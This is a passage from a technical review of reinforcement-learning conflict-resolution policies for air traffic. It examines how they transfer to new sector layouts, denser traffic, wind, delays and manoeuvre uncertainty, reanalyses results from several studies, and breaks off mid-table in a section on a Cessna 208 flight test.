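At the tightest spacing, both the layout and the density differ from those in training. The average interval falls from 4.5 minutes to 2.8, so about 1.6 times as many aircraft enter per hour. The failure rate rises by a factor of about 1.4 on B and D but 2.6 on C, which goes from the easiest of the three layouts to the hardest. A test at one density can therefore be misleading about which sectors suit a policy. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher failure rates to the policy's training at the default spacing, but they did not test it on A at the tighter spacing, which would have shown the effect of density alone.

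Some of the same researchers later saw the policy's dependence on traffic density as a reason to control the traffic as well as the policy. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (Chen, Evans and colleagues, 2024) combines learned conflict resolution for air taxis and delivery aircraft with a planning stage that limits demand in advance, so that the policy handles less dense traffic.

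### Unfamiliar sectors or harder ones

Guo and colleagues trained no policy on sectors B, C or D, so their experiment measures how much performance drops in those sectors but not how far it falls short of a policy trained there. Other results provide part of this missing comparison.

Layout B, like A, comes from the 2020 study, in which Brittain and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of their sectors. Their policy for B scored 30.0 in all 200 test runs, with the same 3-to-6-minute spacing. The policy trained on A scored 24.60 on B, a shortfall of about 5.4 aircraft out of 30. That is also about 5.4 below the 29.99 scored by a policy trained and tested on A, so nearly all of the drop seems to come from B being unfamiliar rather than harder. The comparison is approximate because the two studies' inputs differ slightly. B took longer to learn, at 17,390 training episodes against 3,994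 for A, but policies trained and tested on the same layout scored about the same on both.

Still, much of what the policy had learned about crossings in A evidently carried over to B. Aircraft that chose their speed changes at random scored 10.36 on B, and the policy from A achieved a little over 70% of the improvement over that score that training on B would have brought.

On C, one version of the run-time remedy described below scored 30.00 at the default spacing with the same trained weights, which is indirect evidence that speed changes could resolve the traffic there. No version scored above 26.20 on D. D may be a harder sector, or the policy may have been less suited to it than to C. Only a policy trained on D could settle which.

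All these results appear to come from a single trained network, and another that scored equally well on A might have transferred noticeably better or worse.

### Voting among disturbed copies

Guo and colleagues' main aim was to make an existing policy safer without retraining it. They added a module that runs the network many times for each decision, with small random changes, and then takes a vote. It has two parts. The first is dropout, which switches off units in the network at random. Researchers often use dropout during training, and leaving it on afterwards gives a rough indication of how uncertain the network is. The second is random noise in the inputs. For each aircraft, every 12 seconds, the module works as follows:

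1. It makes five copies of the input. Every value is already scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the module adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each, cutting off any result outside that range.
2. It runs the network five times on each copy. In each run, every unit in the two hidden layers that have dropout has a 20% chance of being switched off. The five runs may select different actions.
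3. For each copy, it draws one action at random, in proportion to how often the five runs selected it.
4. The aircraft takes the action that wins a majority vote among the five copies.

Guo and colleagues also tested each part separately. The noise-only version makes five noisy copies, runs the network once on each and takes a vote. The dropout-only version runs the network five times on the exact input and draws one of the resulting actions at random. These are the shares of aircraft that failed at the default spacing, again out of 30:

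| Layout | Unmodified policy | Noise only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18.0% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| C | 14.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| D | 21.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

All three versions of the module improved on the unmodified policy, but the full version was never the best. In dense traffic, at the tightest spacing, it still cut the failure rate from 24.7% to 12.0% in sector B, from 37.3% to 2.7% in sector C, and from 30.4% to 18.7% in sector D.

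Guo and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between runs. They describe the scores as averages over 50 runs, but an average of 50 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.02, and several scores, including 25.69, are not. Some of the averages must come from a different number of runs. In Brittain and colleagues' tests, scores with random actions had a standard deviation of about 3 aircraft. If these scores varied as much, an average over 50 runs would have a standard error of about 0.4. The improvements of three or four aircraft on B and C would then be far too large to be chance, but most of the differences between the three versions would be too small to interpret, as would the gains at the widest spacing of 0.4 of an aircraft on B and 0.6 on D.

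### When a vote helps

Suppose that each of five copies has a 20% chance of choosing a wrong action, and that their errors are independent. At least three will be wrong only 5.8% of the time, so the vote removes most of the errors. This could happen when the network's output is erratic around an aircraft's situation, with good decisions for most nearby inputs and a bad one for the exact input it received.

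The noise is much larger than a normal position error. If a distance input covered 100 nautical miles, for example, the noise could shift it by up to 10, more than three times the separation minimum. The vote therefore tends to select an action that the network would choose across many similar situations, which probably makes the result less dependent on the details of layout A. Guo and colleagues present the noise as a defence against faulty data, but their tests varied only the layout and spacing.

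If each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong, however, a majority of the five will be wrong 68% of the time, so the vote makes matters worse. If all the copies make the same mistake, the vote changes nothing. In an invented example, a network turns an aircraft when its score for turning is positive, but the score wrongly falls with closing speed, from −0.6 at 28 m/s to −1.4 at 32 m/s. An aircraft closing at 30 m/s should turn, but noise of up to 2 m/s in either direction never makes the score positive, so all five copies vote to hold course. They share the same weights, which came from training that never included such speeds.

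Voting cannot explain the whole improvement either, because the dropout-only version does not use it. That version runs the network five times and picks one of the five answers at random, which gives each action the same probability as a single run would. If one run has a 70% chance of selecting "slow down", the aircraft still has a 70% chance of slowing down. Yet this version eliminated failures on C and did best on D. By the same reasoning, the full module would perform just as well with one run per copy, or five runs per decision instead of 25.

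Randomness itself may have helped. Two aircraft that are equally far from a crossing and flying at the same speed can receive nearly identical inputs. If their copies of the network always select the most probable action, they may both speed up or both slow down, and so arrive together. Dropout sometimes makes one speed up while the other holds its speed. A simple control could test this possible explanation by adding randomness to the unmodified policy's choice of action, without dropout or noise, and checking whether the failure rate falls as much as it did with them.

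Guo and colleagues use disagreement between the runs only to select an action, but it might also be useful as a warning. When the runs disagree, the policy is probably in a situation where small details change its decision, and a system could alert a controller or switch to a simpler rule. Such a warning would miss cases where every run selects the same wrong action, so it could not be the only protection. The score also ignores speed changes, which Brittain and colleagues had penalised slightly in training because unnecessary ones are undesirable. The improvement in separation may therefore have come with many more speed changes.

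Aircraft in the simulation cannot turn or climb to avoid a conflict, so the policy has fewer ways to recover from a late decision than a controller would.

### Training on more than one layout

Guo and colleagues think their module is most useful before a policy has adapted to a new sector through further training. This adaptation could be quick, at least in simulation. Brittain and colleagues took a policy trained on one of their three sectors and continued its training on a random mix of all three. It averaged a perfect score over 150 consecutive episodes after 908 episodes, or 15 to 20 minutes of computing. A network starting from random weights needed 37,172 episodes to reach the same standard.

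The result also shows that a single network of this kind can handle several layouts, so the poor transfer from A to B was probably due to narrow training rather than limited network capacity. But a policy trained on three sectors may still fail in a fourth. The training of a newer transformer-based policy goes further by varying the layout throughout.

Fremond, Xu and Inalhan (2025), in *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution*, examined a wider range of layouts, for drones and air taxis over cities. Their solver runs on the ground, makes decisions centrally, and sends each aircraft a change of speed or flight level. Being able to change flight level makes some conflicts much easier to resolve. Like D2MAV-A, the solver applies one shared policy to all the aircraft, but it handles a varying number of intruders with a recurrent network that processes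 them one after another. It also normalises its inputs to help the policy apply to many kinds of conflict.

Fremond and colleagues built eight test cases, ranging from one intersection to several, including some in which flights share a route and others in which each flight has its own reserved volume of airspace. A ninth case covers all the possible configurations in cruising flight. They then tested different trained models on cases other than the ones each was trained on, and assessed safety with standards borrowed from airborne collision avoidance systems. They conclude that the solver is adaptable, but this general conclusion does not rank the individual transfers. A later study by Fremond, Xu and colleagues, *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, adds degraded conditions and non-cooperative traffic.

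A model trained on the ninth case has trained on every configuration, so a good result on one of the other eight shows that it is versatile within its training conditions. A model trained on a single intersection and tested on several must instead transfer what it learned to new layouts. Comparing it with a model trained on several intersections would measure the shortfall for each pair of configurations, and could show which layout features are most important to include in training.

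## A policy trained on randomly varied route crossings

Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, tried to prevent poor transfer like that in the fixed-sector test. They described every intruder relative to the ownship, replaced the attention network with a transformer, and varied the route crossing in every training episode. The policy gives speed instructions to air taxis that can hover.

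### Positions without a map

The policy receives the ownship's airspeed and the difference between that and the flight's preferred speed. For each intruder, it receives the distance to the separation boundary (5 nautical miles) and to the NMAC boundary (500 feet), and a flag that marks a loss of separation. It also receives the intruder's bearing from the ownship's nose, as a sine and a cosine, so that bearings of 359 degrees and 1 degree produce similar inputs.

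The last two inputs describe relative motion. If $\mathbf{p}$ points from the ownship to the intruder, $\mathbf{v}$ is the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's, and $R$ turns a vector a quarter-turn anticlockwise, they are

$$v_{rad} = \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{p}\|}, \qquad v_{tan} = \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot R\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{p}\|}$$

Suppose the ownship flies north at 100 knots, and an intruder 6 nautical miles to the east and 8 to the north flies west at 100 knots. The intruder is 10 miles away and 37 degrees to the right of the nose. The radial velocity is −140 knots, so the gap is closing, and the tangential velocity is 20 knots. Rotating the whole scene, or moving it to another sector, changes none of these numbers. They also determine the closest point of approach. The miss distance is $\|\mathbf{p}\|\,|v_{tan}| / \sqrt{v_{rad}^2 + v_{tan}^2}$, which here is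 1.4 nautical miles, reached in 252 seconds.

Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2023), in *Using Relative State Transformer Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much relative inputs help. They put 20 aircraft in a randomly generated airspace of about 10,000 square kilometres and trained two kinds of network, each in one version with map coordinates and another with relative ones. At the best point in training, an aircraft running the simpler network spent 4.85 of an episode's 150 time steps in loss of separation with map coordinates and 0.40 with relative coordinates. For a transformer, the figure fell from 15.52 to 0.77. Two conflicts that differ only in place and orientation are identical in relative coordinates, so the network has less to learn.

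Drone swarms show a similar benefit. In *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies with built-in rotation and translation symmetry flew eight quadrotors with average collision rates of 2.5% and 4.2%, compared with 7.4% to 16.1% for the other designs. The paper's explanation is that collisions are rare in training, so a network restricted to symmetric responses learns more from the few that occur.

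Aziz and Wei's inputs leave out upcoming waypoints, so an intruder that is about to turn produces the same inputs as one that will fly straight on. An earlier policy for air taxis over New York, which Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) described in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, received the next five waypoints of the ownship and of each intruder.

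### Intruders as tokens

A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, processes a set of vectors called tokens. Aziz and Wei convert each intruder's data into a token of 128 numbers and the ownship's data into another token, called the classifier token. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens. After the last layer, the model computes the action probabilities and the value estimate from the classifier token alone.

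The older attention network compares the ownship with each intruder but not the intruders with each other. A transformer needs at least two layers to do both. In the first layer, the classifier token attends to the intruder tokens in their original form, so any information they exchange there can reach it only in the second. The one-layer model is therefore similar to the older network. The main differences are that it has 16 sets of attention weights and uses the ownship's data from the start.

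### Random crossings

Each training episode takes place in a circular sector with a radius of about 30 nautical miles, simulated in BlueSky. Two straight routes cross at the centre at a random angle. Between 1 and 20 aircraft enter at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes, with desired speeds of 60 to 120 knots. Every second, the policy raises an aircraft's speed by 5 knots, lowers it by 5 knots or leaves it unchanged, and it can slow the aircraft to a hover.

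When no conflict is predicted, the reward grows as the aircraft approaches its desired speed. A predicted conflict brings a penalty that rises as the time until loss of separation shrinks. Once separation is lost, the penalty rises as the aircraft get closer together, so moving them apart still improves the reward. An NMAC carries a penalty of 100, and the simulator removes the aircraft involved. It also removes any aircraft more than 20 minutes overdue, because hovering aircraft could otherwise block each other forever.

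Random layouts are an established remedy for brittleness in reinforcement learning for games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. A random crossing angle gives a practically unlimited number of layouts, but they all have two straight routes. This could matter because Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, found that success on human-designed levels depended heavily on the program that generated the training levels.

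### Three unfamiliar layouts

Aziz and Wei trained transformers with one, two and three layers, three times each, on about 75 days of simulated traffic. They tested them on the training layout and three new ones, alongside an attention-only baseline:

- **Merge:** three routes converge at one point.
- **Merge and crossing:** three routes converge, and a four-way intersection follows downstream.
- **Random routes:** each route joins two points on the sector boundary through a random waypoint, with at most 10 aircraft.

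They rotated the first two at random, although this adds little difficulty for a policy whose inputs do not change under rotation. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes and the three trained copies of each model. Each cell gives the time in loss of separation per episode, summed over all pairs of aircraft, followed by the number of NMACs per 1,000 episodes.

| Layout | Attention only | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
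|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,191 s; 81 | 1,016 s; 5 | 1,874 s; 1 | 899 s; 40 |
| Merge | 225 s; 5 | 30 s; 1 | 273 s; 1 | 713 s; 25 |
| Merge and crossing | 556 s; 10 | 97 s; 0 | 462 s; 0 | 599 s; 73 |
| Random routes | 1,486 s; 12 | 1,569 s; 3 | 2,002 s; 0 | 1,654 s; 9 |

Aziz and Wei conclude that the one-layer model is the best of the four. It is clearly the best at limiting time in loss of separation on the two merging layouts, but the ranking for NMACs is less certain. The spread of the results is consistent with 3,000 runs per layout, with each NMAC counted once for each aircraft. If so, the one-layer model had about 6 NMACs in 9,000 runs on new layouts and the two-layer model had 1, which are too few to rank the two models. The baseline had about 40 and the three-layer model about 160.

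The published overall averages also include the training layout, which makes the three-layer model look better. Its overall time in loss of separation is 966 seconds, the second lowest after the one-layer model's 678. On the three new layouts alone, the averages are 565 seconds for one layer, 756 for the baseline, 913 for two layers and 989 for three. On these layouts, both deeper transformers do worse than the baseline, the older design they were meant to improve on.

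### Why the new layouts were easier

On the merging layouts, the one-layer model spent 30 and 97 seconds in loss of separation, compared with 1,016 on the layout it had trained on. Its performance drop is negative, so these layouts must have been easier, but lighter traffic doesn't explain why. Aziz and Wei group the episodes by the largest number of aircraft in the sector at once, and the group averages imply roughly how large each group was. With the one-layer model, 11 or more aircraft were present at some point in about a quarter of merge episodes and a third of merge-and-crossing episodes, compared with less than a tenth in training.

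Desired speed is a more likely reason. It was 110 knots for every aircraft on the merging layouts, but ranged from 60 to 120 knots in training. On a 60-mile route, an aircraft flying at 120 knots would catch one flying at 60 that entered 20 minutes earlier. An aircraft can't pass another on the same route without a loss of separation, so the policy has to slow the faster one.

Some training crossings may also have had no solution. Aziz and Wei required the ends of the two routes to be at least 5 nautical miles apart. At that minimum, the routes cross at about 10 degrees and lie within 5 nautical miles of each other along their whole length. If two aircraft enter from opposite ends, one on each route, they cannot pass with the required separation at any speeds.

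The next table shows the effect of density. Each cell gives the time in loss of separation and the share of time that aircraft flew within 10 knots of their desired speed.

| Layout | Most aircraft at once | Attention only | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 5 | 108 s; 65% | 119 s; 84% | 190 s; 82% | 92 s; 87% |
| | 6–10 | 1,771 s; 58% | 1,120 s; 71% | 2,216 s; 65% | 1,018 s; 73% |
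| | 11 or more | 11,727 s; 37% | 4,060 s; 49% | 6,456 s; 42% | 3,161 s; 54% |
| Merge | Up to 5 | 4 s; 67% | 1 s; 83% | 4 s; 79% | 131 s; 86% |
| | 6–10 | 56 s; 65% | 13 s; 76% | 98 s; 70% | 387 s; 78% |
| | 11 or more | 651 s; 56% | 79 s; 57% | 745 s; 54% | 1,545 s; 66% |
| Merge and crossing | Up to 5 | 0 s; 68% | 0 s; 84% | 4 s; 81% | 5 s; 87% |
| | 6–10 | 157 s; 59% | 37 s; 70% | 206 s; 64% | 249 s; 73% |
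| | 11 or more | 1,246 s; 50% | 215 s; 55% | 962 s; 48% | 1,271 s; 60% |
| Random routes | Up to 3 | 150 s; 54% | 224 s; 77% | 307 s; 76% | 218 s; 77% |
| | 4–6 | 1,415 s; 54% | 1,480 s; 69% | 1,997 s; 67% | 1,602 s; 68% |
| | 7 or more | 3,525 s; 52% | 3,626 s; 61% | 4,421 s; 60% | 3,682 s; 62% |

No model had an NMAC in the lightest traffic on any new layout. In the densest group, the three-layer model had 177 per 1,000 episodes on the merge-and-crossing layout, while the one-layer model had at most 9 per 1,000 in any group on any layout. The groups are not quite comparable across models, because a policy that slows aircraft keeps more of them in the sector, which moves some of its episodes into a denser group.

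### The limits of speed control

On random routes, the one-layer model no longer leads. Its 1,569 seconds is slightly worse than the baseline's 1,486, but results vary so much between episodes that the difference could be due to chance. All four models did badly on these routes, with at most half as many aircraft as on the other layouts.

Aziz and Wei blame the restriction to speed changes. Some random layouts have no solution unless every aircraft hovers, so they let the simulator remove an aircraft that has lost separation and can slow to a stop. This rule shortens the recorded time in loss of separation and may favour policies that stop aircraft readily. The similar results of four different networks support the explanation, since a better network cannot help much if the available actions allow no solution. But these routes also bend at a waypoint, whereas the training routes were straight.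 If the baseline, like the other models, had no information about planned turns, that could also have hurt all four.

### Why deeper models did worse

One of the two reasons Aziz and Wei suggest for the deeper transformers' weaker results is that larger networks may have needed more than the 200 training updates each model received. Cobbe and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, but with 200 million time steps of training per game. Aziz and Wei used 75 days of simulated traffic, or about 6.6 million seconds, though many of those seconds contain several aircraft.

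However, too little training does not fully explain the three-layer model's results on the merge, because on the training layout it had the least time in loss of separation of all four models. On the merge it had 24 times as much as the one-layer model. Even with five or fewer aircraft, it had 131 seconds, compared with less than one second for the one-layer model. It seems to have learned crossings well but carried little of that over to merges. A designer who saw only its separation times and speeds in training might well have chosen it.

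The second suggestion is that deeper models optimized more for the speed reward, which is available at almost every step, and less for avoiding the rarer conflict penalties. This fits the three-layer model, which kept closest to its desired speeds and had the most NMACs on new layouts, but not the two-layer model, which strayed further from its desired speeds than the other two transformers and had the fewest NMACs.

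Extra layers may add little here. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Comparing attention-based methods with long short-term memory for state encoding*, point out that fixed airways and speed-only control limit how aircraft interact, which makes it easier to tell which intruders matter. A test with free turns might favour a network that can compare intruders with one another.

### Transfer without varied layouts

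Aziz and Wei changed the inputs and the training layouts together, so their results do not show how much the random crossings contributed. A policy can transfer to some new layouts without training on random crossings. In *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026) trained a policy for air taxis in a single straight corridor with five aircraft, varying only the corridor's length and the aircraft's starting positions and headings. The policy controls turning and acceleration. Its inputs describe the two nearest aircraft relative to the ownship, and the ownship's position relative to the corridor. They then ran the policy unchanged on networks of corridors with 10 to 40 aircraft. In this table, "too close" means within 150 metres of another aircraft.

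| Network | Time too close, 10 aircraft | Time too close, 40 aircraft | Routes completed, 10 aircraft | Routes completed, 40 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 1.25% | 1.48% | 99% | 90% |
| Two merges in sequence | 4.76% | 5.78% | 96% | 88% |
| Split, then merge | 0.61% | 0.97% | 99% | 98% |
| 18 corridors | 3.7% | 3.3% | 99% | 97% |

The largest network was not the hardest, because each aircraft receives data on only one corridor at a time, which makes a long route a series of tasks much like the one in training. Training did not include other traffic joining the route, and two merges close together concentrate that traffic. Aloor and colleagues say that aircraft are too close less than 5% of the time even in congested networks, but the double merge exceeded 5% with 30 and 40 aircraft. They intend the policy to work ahead of a separate safety system that prevents collisions, so these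 percentages measure how often that system would have to intervene.

### What a test of layout transfer would need

Neither study trained a policy on its test layouts, so neither can measure how far its policy falls short of one that was trained on them. The one-layer model's 97 seconds on the merge-and-crossing layout could be close to the best possible or several times worse. A small drop in performance from training to testing would not settle this, because, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, a policy that acts at random also performs about equally well in both.

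Work on games provides a model for the comparison. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares an agent trained across many environments with specialists trained only on the target environment for the same number of updates. The generalist performed better, although it had not trained on the targets. For air traffic, the specialists would be policies trained only on merges or only on random routes, and some of them should train until they stop improving.

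Training another policy on one fixed crossing, with the same polar inputs, would show how much the random angles help. The traffic also has to match across layouts. Aziz and Wei changed the desired speeds on the merges, and the number of aircraft and the removal rule on the random routes, so the differences between layouts partly reflect those changes. Position errors don't explain the differences, because the position data was error-free throughout, but this also means the tests don't show how the policy would handle faulty reports.

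The random routes should also be tested with a planner that knows every route in advance and searches for the best set of speeds, to show how much speed control can achieve. If its aircraft also spent around 1,500 seconds in loss of separation, the policies would have little left to learn on that layout, and only turns or climbs could reduce that time.

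## Wind, delayed manoeuvres and unknown intent

Wind and delay change where a manoeuvre takes the aircraft, whereas a new traffic density or route layout puts the policy in unfamiliar situations but leaves the effect of each manoeuvre unchanged. An intruder that turns unexpectedly can make a manoeuvre ineffective even when it is flown as planned. Several research groups have trained conflict resolvers with such disturbances, and some describe the result as robust. Most of these tests used the same disturbance as training, so they show what a policy can learn to handle but not how it responds to a disturbance absent from training.

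### How wind shifts a crossing

If the forecast wind is wrong by 20 knots along an aircraft's direction of flight, after 10 minutes the aircraft will be 3.3 nautical miles from its predicted position (20 × 10/60), which is two-thirds of the 5-mile en-route separation minimum.

Much of this error can cancel. If two aircraft hold their headings and airspeeds and meet the same unexpected wind, both drift 3.3 miles in the same direction, and the wind does not change the distance between them. The formula for the closest point of approach uses relative velocity, which is the difference between the two aircraft's velocities, so a wind they share cancels out.

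An unexpected wind still changes the spacing between aircraft that follow routes over the ground, as airliners usually do. Suppose two aircraft are flying at 450 knots towards the same crossing, one eastbound and one northbound, with an unexpected 20-knot wind from the west. The eastbound aircraft arrives 3.3 miles ahead of its prediction. The northbound one turns 2.5 degrees into the wind to stay on its route, which reduces its ground speed by less than half a knot, so it arrives on time. Nearly the whole error therefore becomes an error in the spacing between them. *Priority-based intelligent resolution method of multi-aircraft flight conflicts* (Sui, Zhou and Cui, 2024) includes this asymmetry in its conflict detector. The sideways error stays constant, because the flight management system corrects it, while the error along the route grows steadily with time.

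The wind may also differ between the two aircraft. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) models wind as a random field in which the correlation between two points a distance $d$ apart is

$$\rho = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

where $l$ is a length scale fitted to wind measurements. If each aircraft's wind error has a standard deviation of 20 knots, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ knots. The last column assumes that the errors persist for 10 minutes.

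| Distance between the aircraft | Correlation | Typical relative error | Error in spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 knots | 0 NM |
| Half the length scale | 0.88 | 9.7 knots | 1.6 NM |
| One length scale | 0.61 | 17.7 knots | 3.0 NM |
| Three length scales | 0.01 | 28.1 knots | 4.7 NM |

When two aircraft are far apart, the error in the spacing between them is larger than the error in either aircraft's position. A simulator that applies one uniform wind to the whole sector omits this effect.

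### Late turns and unannounced turns

An aircraft at 450 knots that turns by 22.5 degrees moves sideways at about 172 knots, so it needs 105 seconds to gain 5 miles of clearance. Starting the turn three seconds late reduces the clearance at any moment by 0.14 miles, and starting 30 seconds late reduces it by 1.4 miles. Short delays therefore matter mainly in conflicts where the policy acts only at the last moment.

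Delay can also cause errors in a policy trained without it. After the policy instructs a turn, the next observation still shows the old heading, as if no instruction had been given. In training, that observation occurred only when the aircraft still needed to turn, so the policy may instruct a second turn when the first would have been enough.

Unknown intent can produce much larger errors. An intruder at 480 knots covers 8 miles a minute. If it turns by 30 degrees two minutes before the closest point of approach, it ends up 2 × 16 × sin 15° = 8.3 miles from where the straight-line projection put it. The turn could remove a conflict or create one, and it could bring the intruder towards an ownship that has just moved out of its way. The intruder may be following a flight plan that the policy's inputs leave out, which is a different problem from an intruder that refuses to cooperate.

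### Manoeuvres that miss their turning points

In *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to resolve a single conflict among other traffic. Each scenario is a circle of airspace with a radius of 50 nautical miles. Two aircraft are due to pass less than 5 miles apart in four to eight minutes, and up to 13 others fly nearby. All fly at 400 knots. The policy sets where the ownship leaves its route and where it turns back towards its exit.

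The simulator then moves both points at random. The error at the first point grows with the distance the ownship has flown to reach it, and the error at the second grows with the length of the detour's outward leg. At the highest uncertainty level, 10%, a 30-mile leg gives a standard deviation of 3 miles. (Pham and colleagues call this figure a variance, which would make the standard deviation 1.7 miles.) Early, short manoeuvres have the smallest errors, which could lead the policy to select them more often.

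Training covered all four uncertainty levels (0, 2%, 5% and 10%), and the policy received the current level as the first number in its input. It was evaluated on 4,800 unseen scenarios from the same generator. A scenario counted as a success only if the policy resolved the conflict and scored at least 40 out of 100 for keeping close to the original route, so some failures may have been safe but long detours.

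| Manoeuvre uncertainty | Success with 2 aircraft | Success with 15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 99% | about 98% |
| 10% | about 91% | about 81% |

The success rate of "over 81%" that Pham and colleagues report is thus for the hardest combination. For intermediate levels, they report the variance of the scores with two aircraft, which was 2.8 times its undisturbed value at 2% uncertainty, 4 times at 5% and 5 times at 10%, so even a small disturbance made the results much less consistent. Pham, Tran and colleagues extended the work in 2022 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic*, reporting success rates in dense traffic of at least 95% at low uncertainty and 87% at medium uncertainty. They found that uncertainty affected performance more than any other factor.

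Adding traffic lowers performance more when manoeuvres are uncertain. Going from 2 to 15 aircraft lowers it by one percentage point when manoeuvres are exact and by ten points at 10% uncertainty. Pham and colleagues' maps of the usable return points show why. With few aircraft, these points form one large region, but extra traffic breaks it into small pieces. A random shift is then more likely to move the policy's chosen return point out of its piece.

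The policy trained with the disturbance and received a measurement of it as an input. The fall from 98% to 81% therefore reflects a harder task and is not evidence for or against brittleness. One way to test for brittleness would be to train at levels up to 5% and test at 10%. Another would be to enter 2% as the input when the true level is 10%, a mistake an operator could easily make.

The errors Pham and colleagues simulate average zero and have no preferred direction, whereas an error in the wind forecast displaces an aircraft from its predicted path in the same direction for the whole manoeuvre. A policy that has learned to leave equal room on all sides may leave too little downwind. The simulator also disturbs only the ownship, so the intruder and the surrounding aircraft fly exactly as predicted.

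Methods without learning also have limits of this kind, but the limits are easier to see. *Robust aircraft conflict resolution under trajectory prediction uncertainty* (Dias and Rey, 2020) uses mathematical optimisation to choose manoeuvres that keep aircraft apart for every velocity error within a range set by the designer, whether the error comes from wind or from measurement. The guarantee does not cover errors outside that range, but the range is stated, whereas a trained network comes with no stated range.

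A policy can also perform worse on new traffic when the disturbance stays the same. Sui and colleagues allowed for position uncertainty by enlarging the protected zone around each aircraft, and trained their policy on conflicts in real airspace structures with 20 to 30 aircraft. It resolved 94% of the training scenarios and 85% of the test scenarios. A test of unfamiliar wind would therefore need a comparison with unseen traffic in familiar wind.

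### Five policies, each with its own disturbance

In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the 2022 SESAR Innovation Days, Badea, Groot and colleagues from Delft and Eurocontrol describe a controller for airliners that they call robust to position errors, delays and wind. They place 10 aircraft in a randomly shaped sector, with random start and target points. Every five seconds, a shared policy receives data on the two aircraft nearest to each aircraft and can change that aircraft's heading by up to 22.5 degrees and its speed by up to a third of its speed range. The required separation is 5 nautical miles.

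They defined three disturbances:

- **Position error:** at each step, the reported position of a surrounding aircraft may be wrong by up to 500 metres in any direction.
- **Wind:** each episode has one uniform wind of up to 30 m/s (58 knots) from a random direction.
- **Delay:** an aircraft may continue as before for up to three seconds before it carries out an instruction.

| Conditions | Losses of separation per episode |
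|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.52 |
| Position error and wind, 50% probability | 0.48 |
| Position error and wind, 100% probability | 0.79 |
| Delay, 50% probability | 0.78 |
| Delay, 100% probability | 0.83 |

Badea and colleagues describe these as results for different policies, each trained in the conditions of its row. One sentence about the experiment mentions adding wind to the "testing environment", but judging by their account of the results, wind was most likely present in training too. The five rows therefore show five policies, each tested in the conditions it was trained in. The policy trained without disturbances was never tested in wind, so the experiment cannot show how it would have performed there.

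The table gives a rough idea of how much harder each disturbance makes the task for a policy that has trained with it. Each figure is an average over 100 episodes, so the first two rows represent 52 and 48 losses of separation, which is no real difference. Badea and colleagues suggest position errors may have helped, by making aircraft react earlier or by breaking the symmetry of head-on encounters. That is possible, but chance explains the result just as well. The increases to around 80 are more likely real. Oddly, though, delaying every instruction did barely more harm than delaying half of them. If each row comes from a single training run, as it appears to, differences between runs may account for part of the increase.

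The disturbances were also mild compared with the separation minimum. An error of 500 metres is about 5% of that minimum, and the simulator draws a new error every five seconds, so successive errors partly average out. A three-second delay reduces clearance by about 0.14 miles in the turn worked out above. The wind's effect on the distance between two aircraft should mostly cancel, even though the wind looks severe, because it is the same everywhere and the policy sets headings and airspeeds, not tracks over the ground. The policy still has to correct a drift of about 7 degrees in the strongest crosswind, using the bearing to its target because its inputs don't include wind.

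"Robust" is also relative to an undisturbed rate of separation losses that is far from operational standards. Episodes lasted 21 minutes on average, so 0.52 losses per episode is about one every 40 minutes among 10 aircraft. Most were not severe, with the aircraft still 4 to 5 miles apart.

In the same paper's only test in unfamiliar conditions, Badea and colleagues ran the undisturbed policy with 20 aircraft instead of 10, and it had 7.22 losses of separation per episode, 14 times as many. Denser traffic is harder for any policy, but another one, trained with 20 aircraft, had only 1.48. That policy could also use a second flight level but rarely did, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The difference is about 5.7 losses per episode, whereas the worst of the trained disturbances added 0.31. The small increases in the table are therefore poor evidence about any condition that was missing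 from training, though untrained wind would not necessarily do as much damage as untrained traffic.

### From a simple simulator to a Cessna

Real aircraft never behave exactly like simulated ones, so a flight test includes at least one disturbance that was absent from training. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a policy that Boeing and university researchers trained in a simple two-dimensional simulator and then demonstrated in Washington State in 2021 on a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop.

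The simulator contains two aircraft in an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. They start on a circle and fly towards its centre, which makes a conflict likely. The policy has to keep the ownship at least 1,000 metres from the intruder and bring it back to its route within 300 seconds. Its inputs are the exact headings and speeds of both aircraft and the exact distance and direction to the intruder and to the goal. Training took about a million episodes, or three years of simulated flight.

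Osipychev and colleagues made the simulated aircraft deliberately less capable than the real one:

| | Simulator | Cessna 208 |
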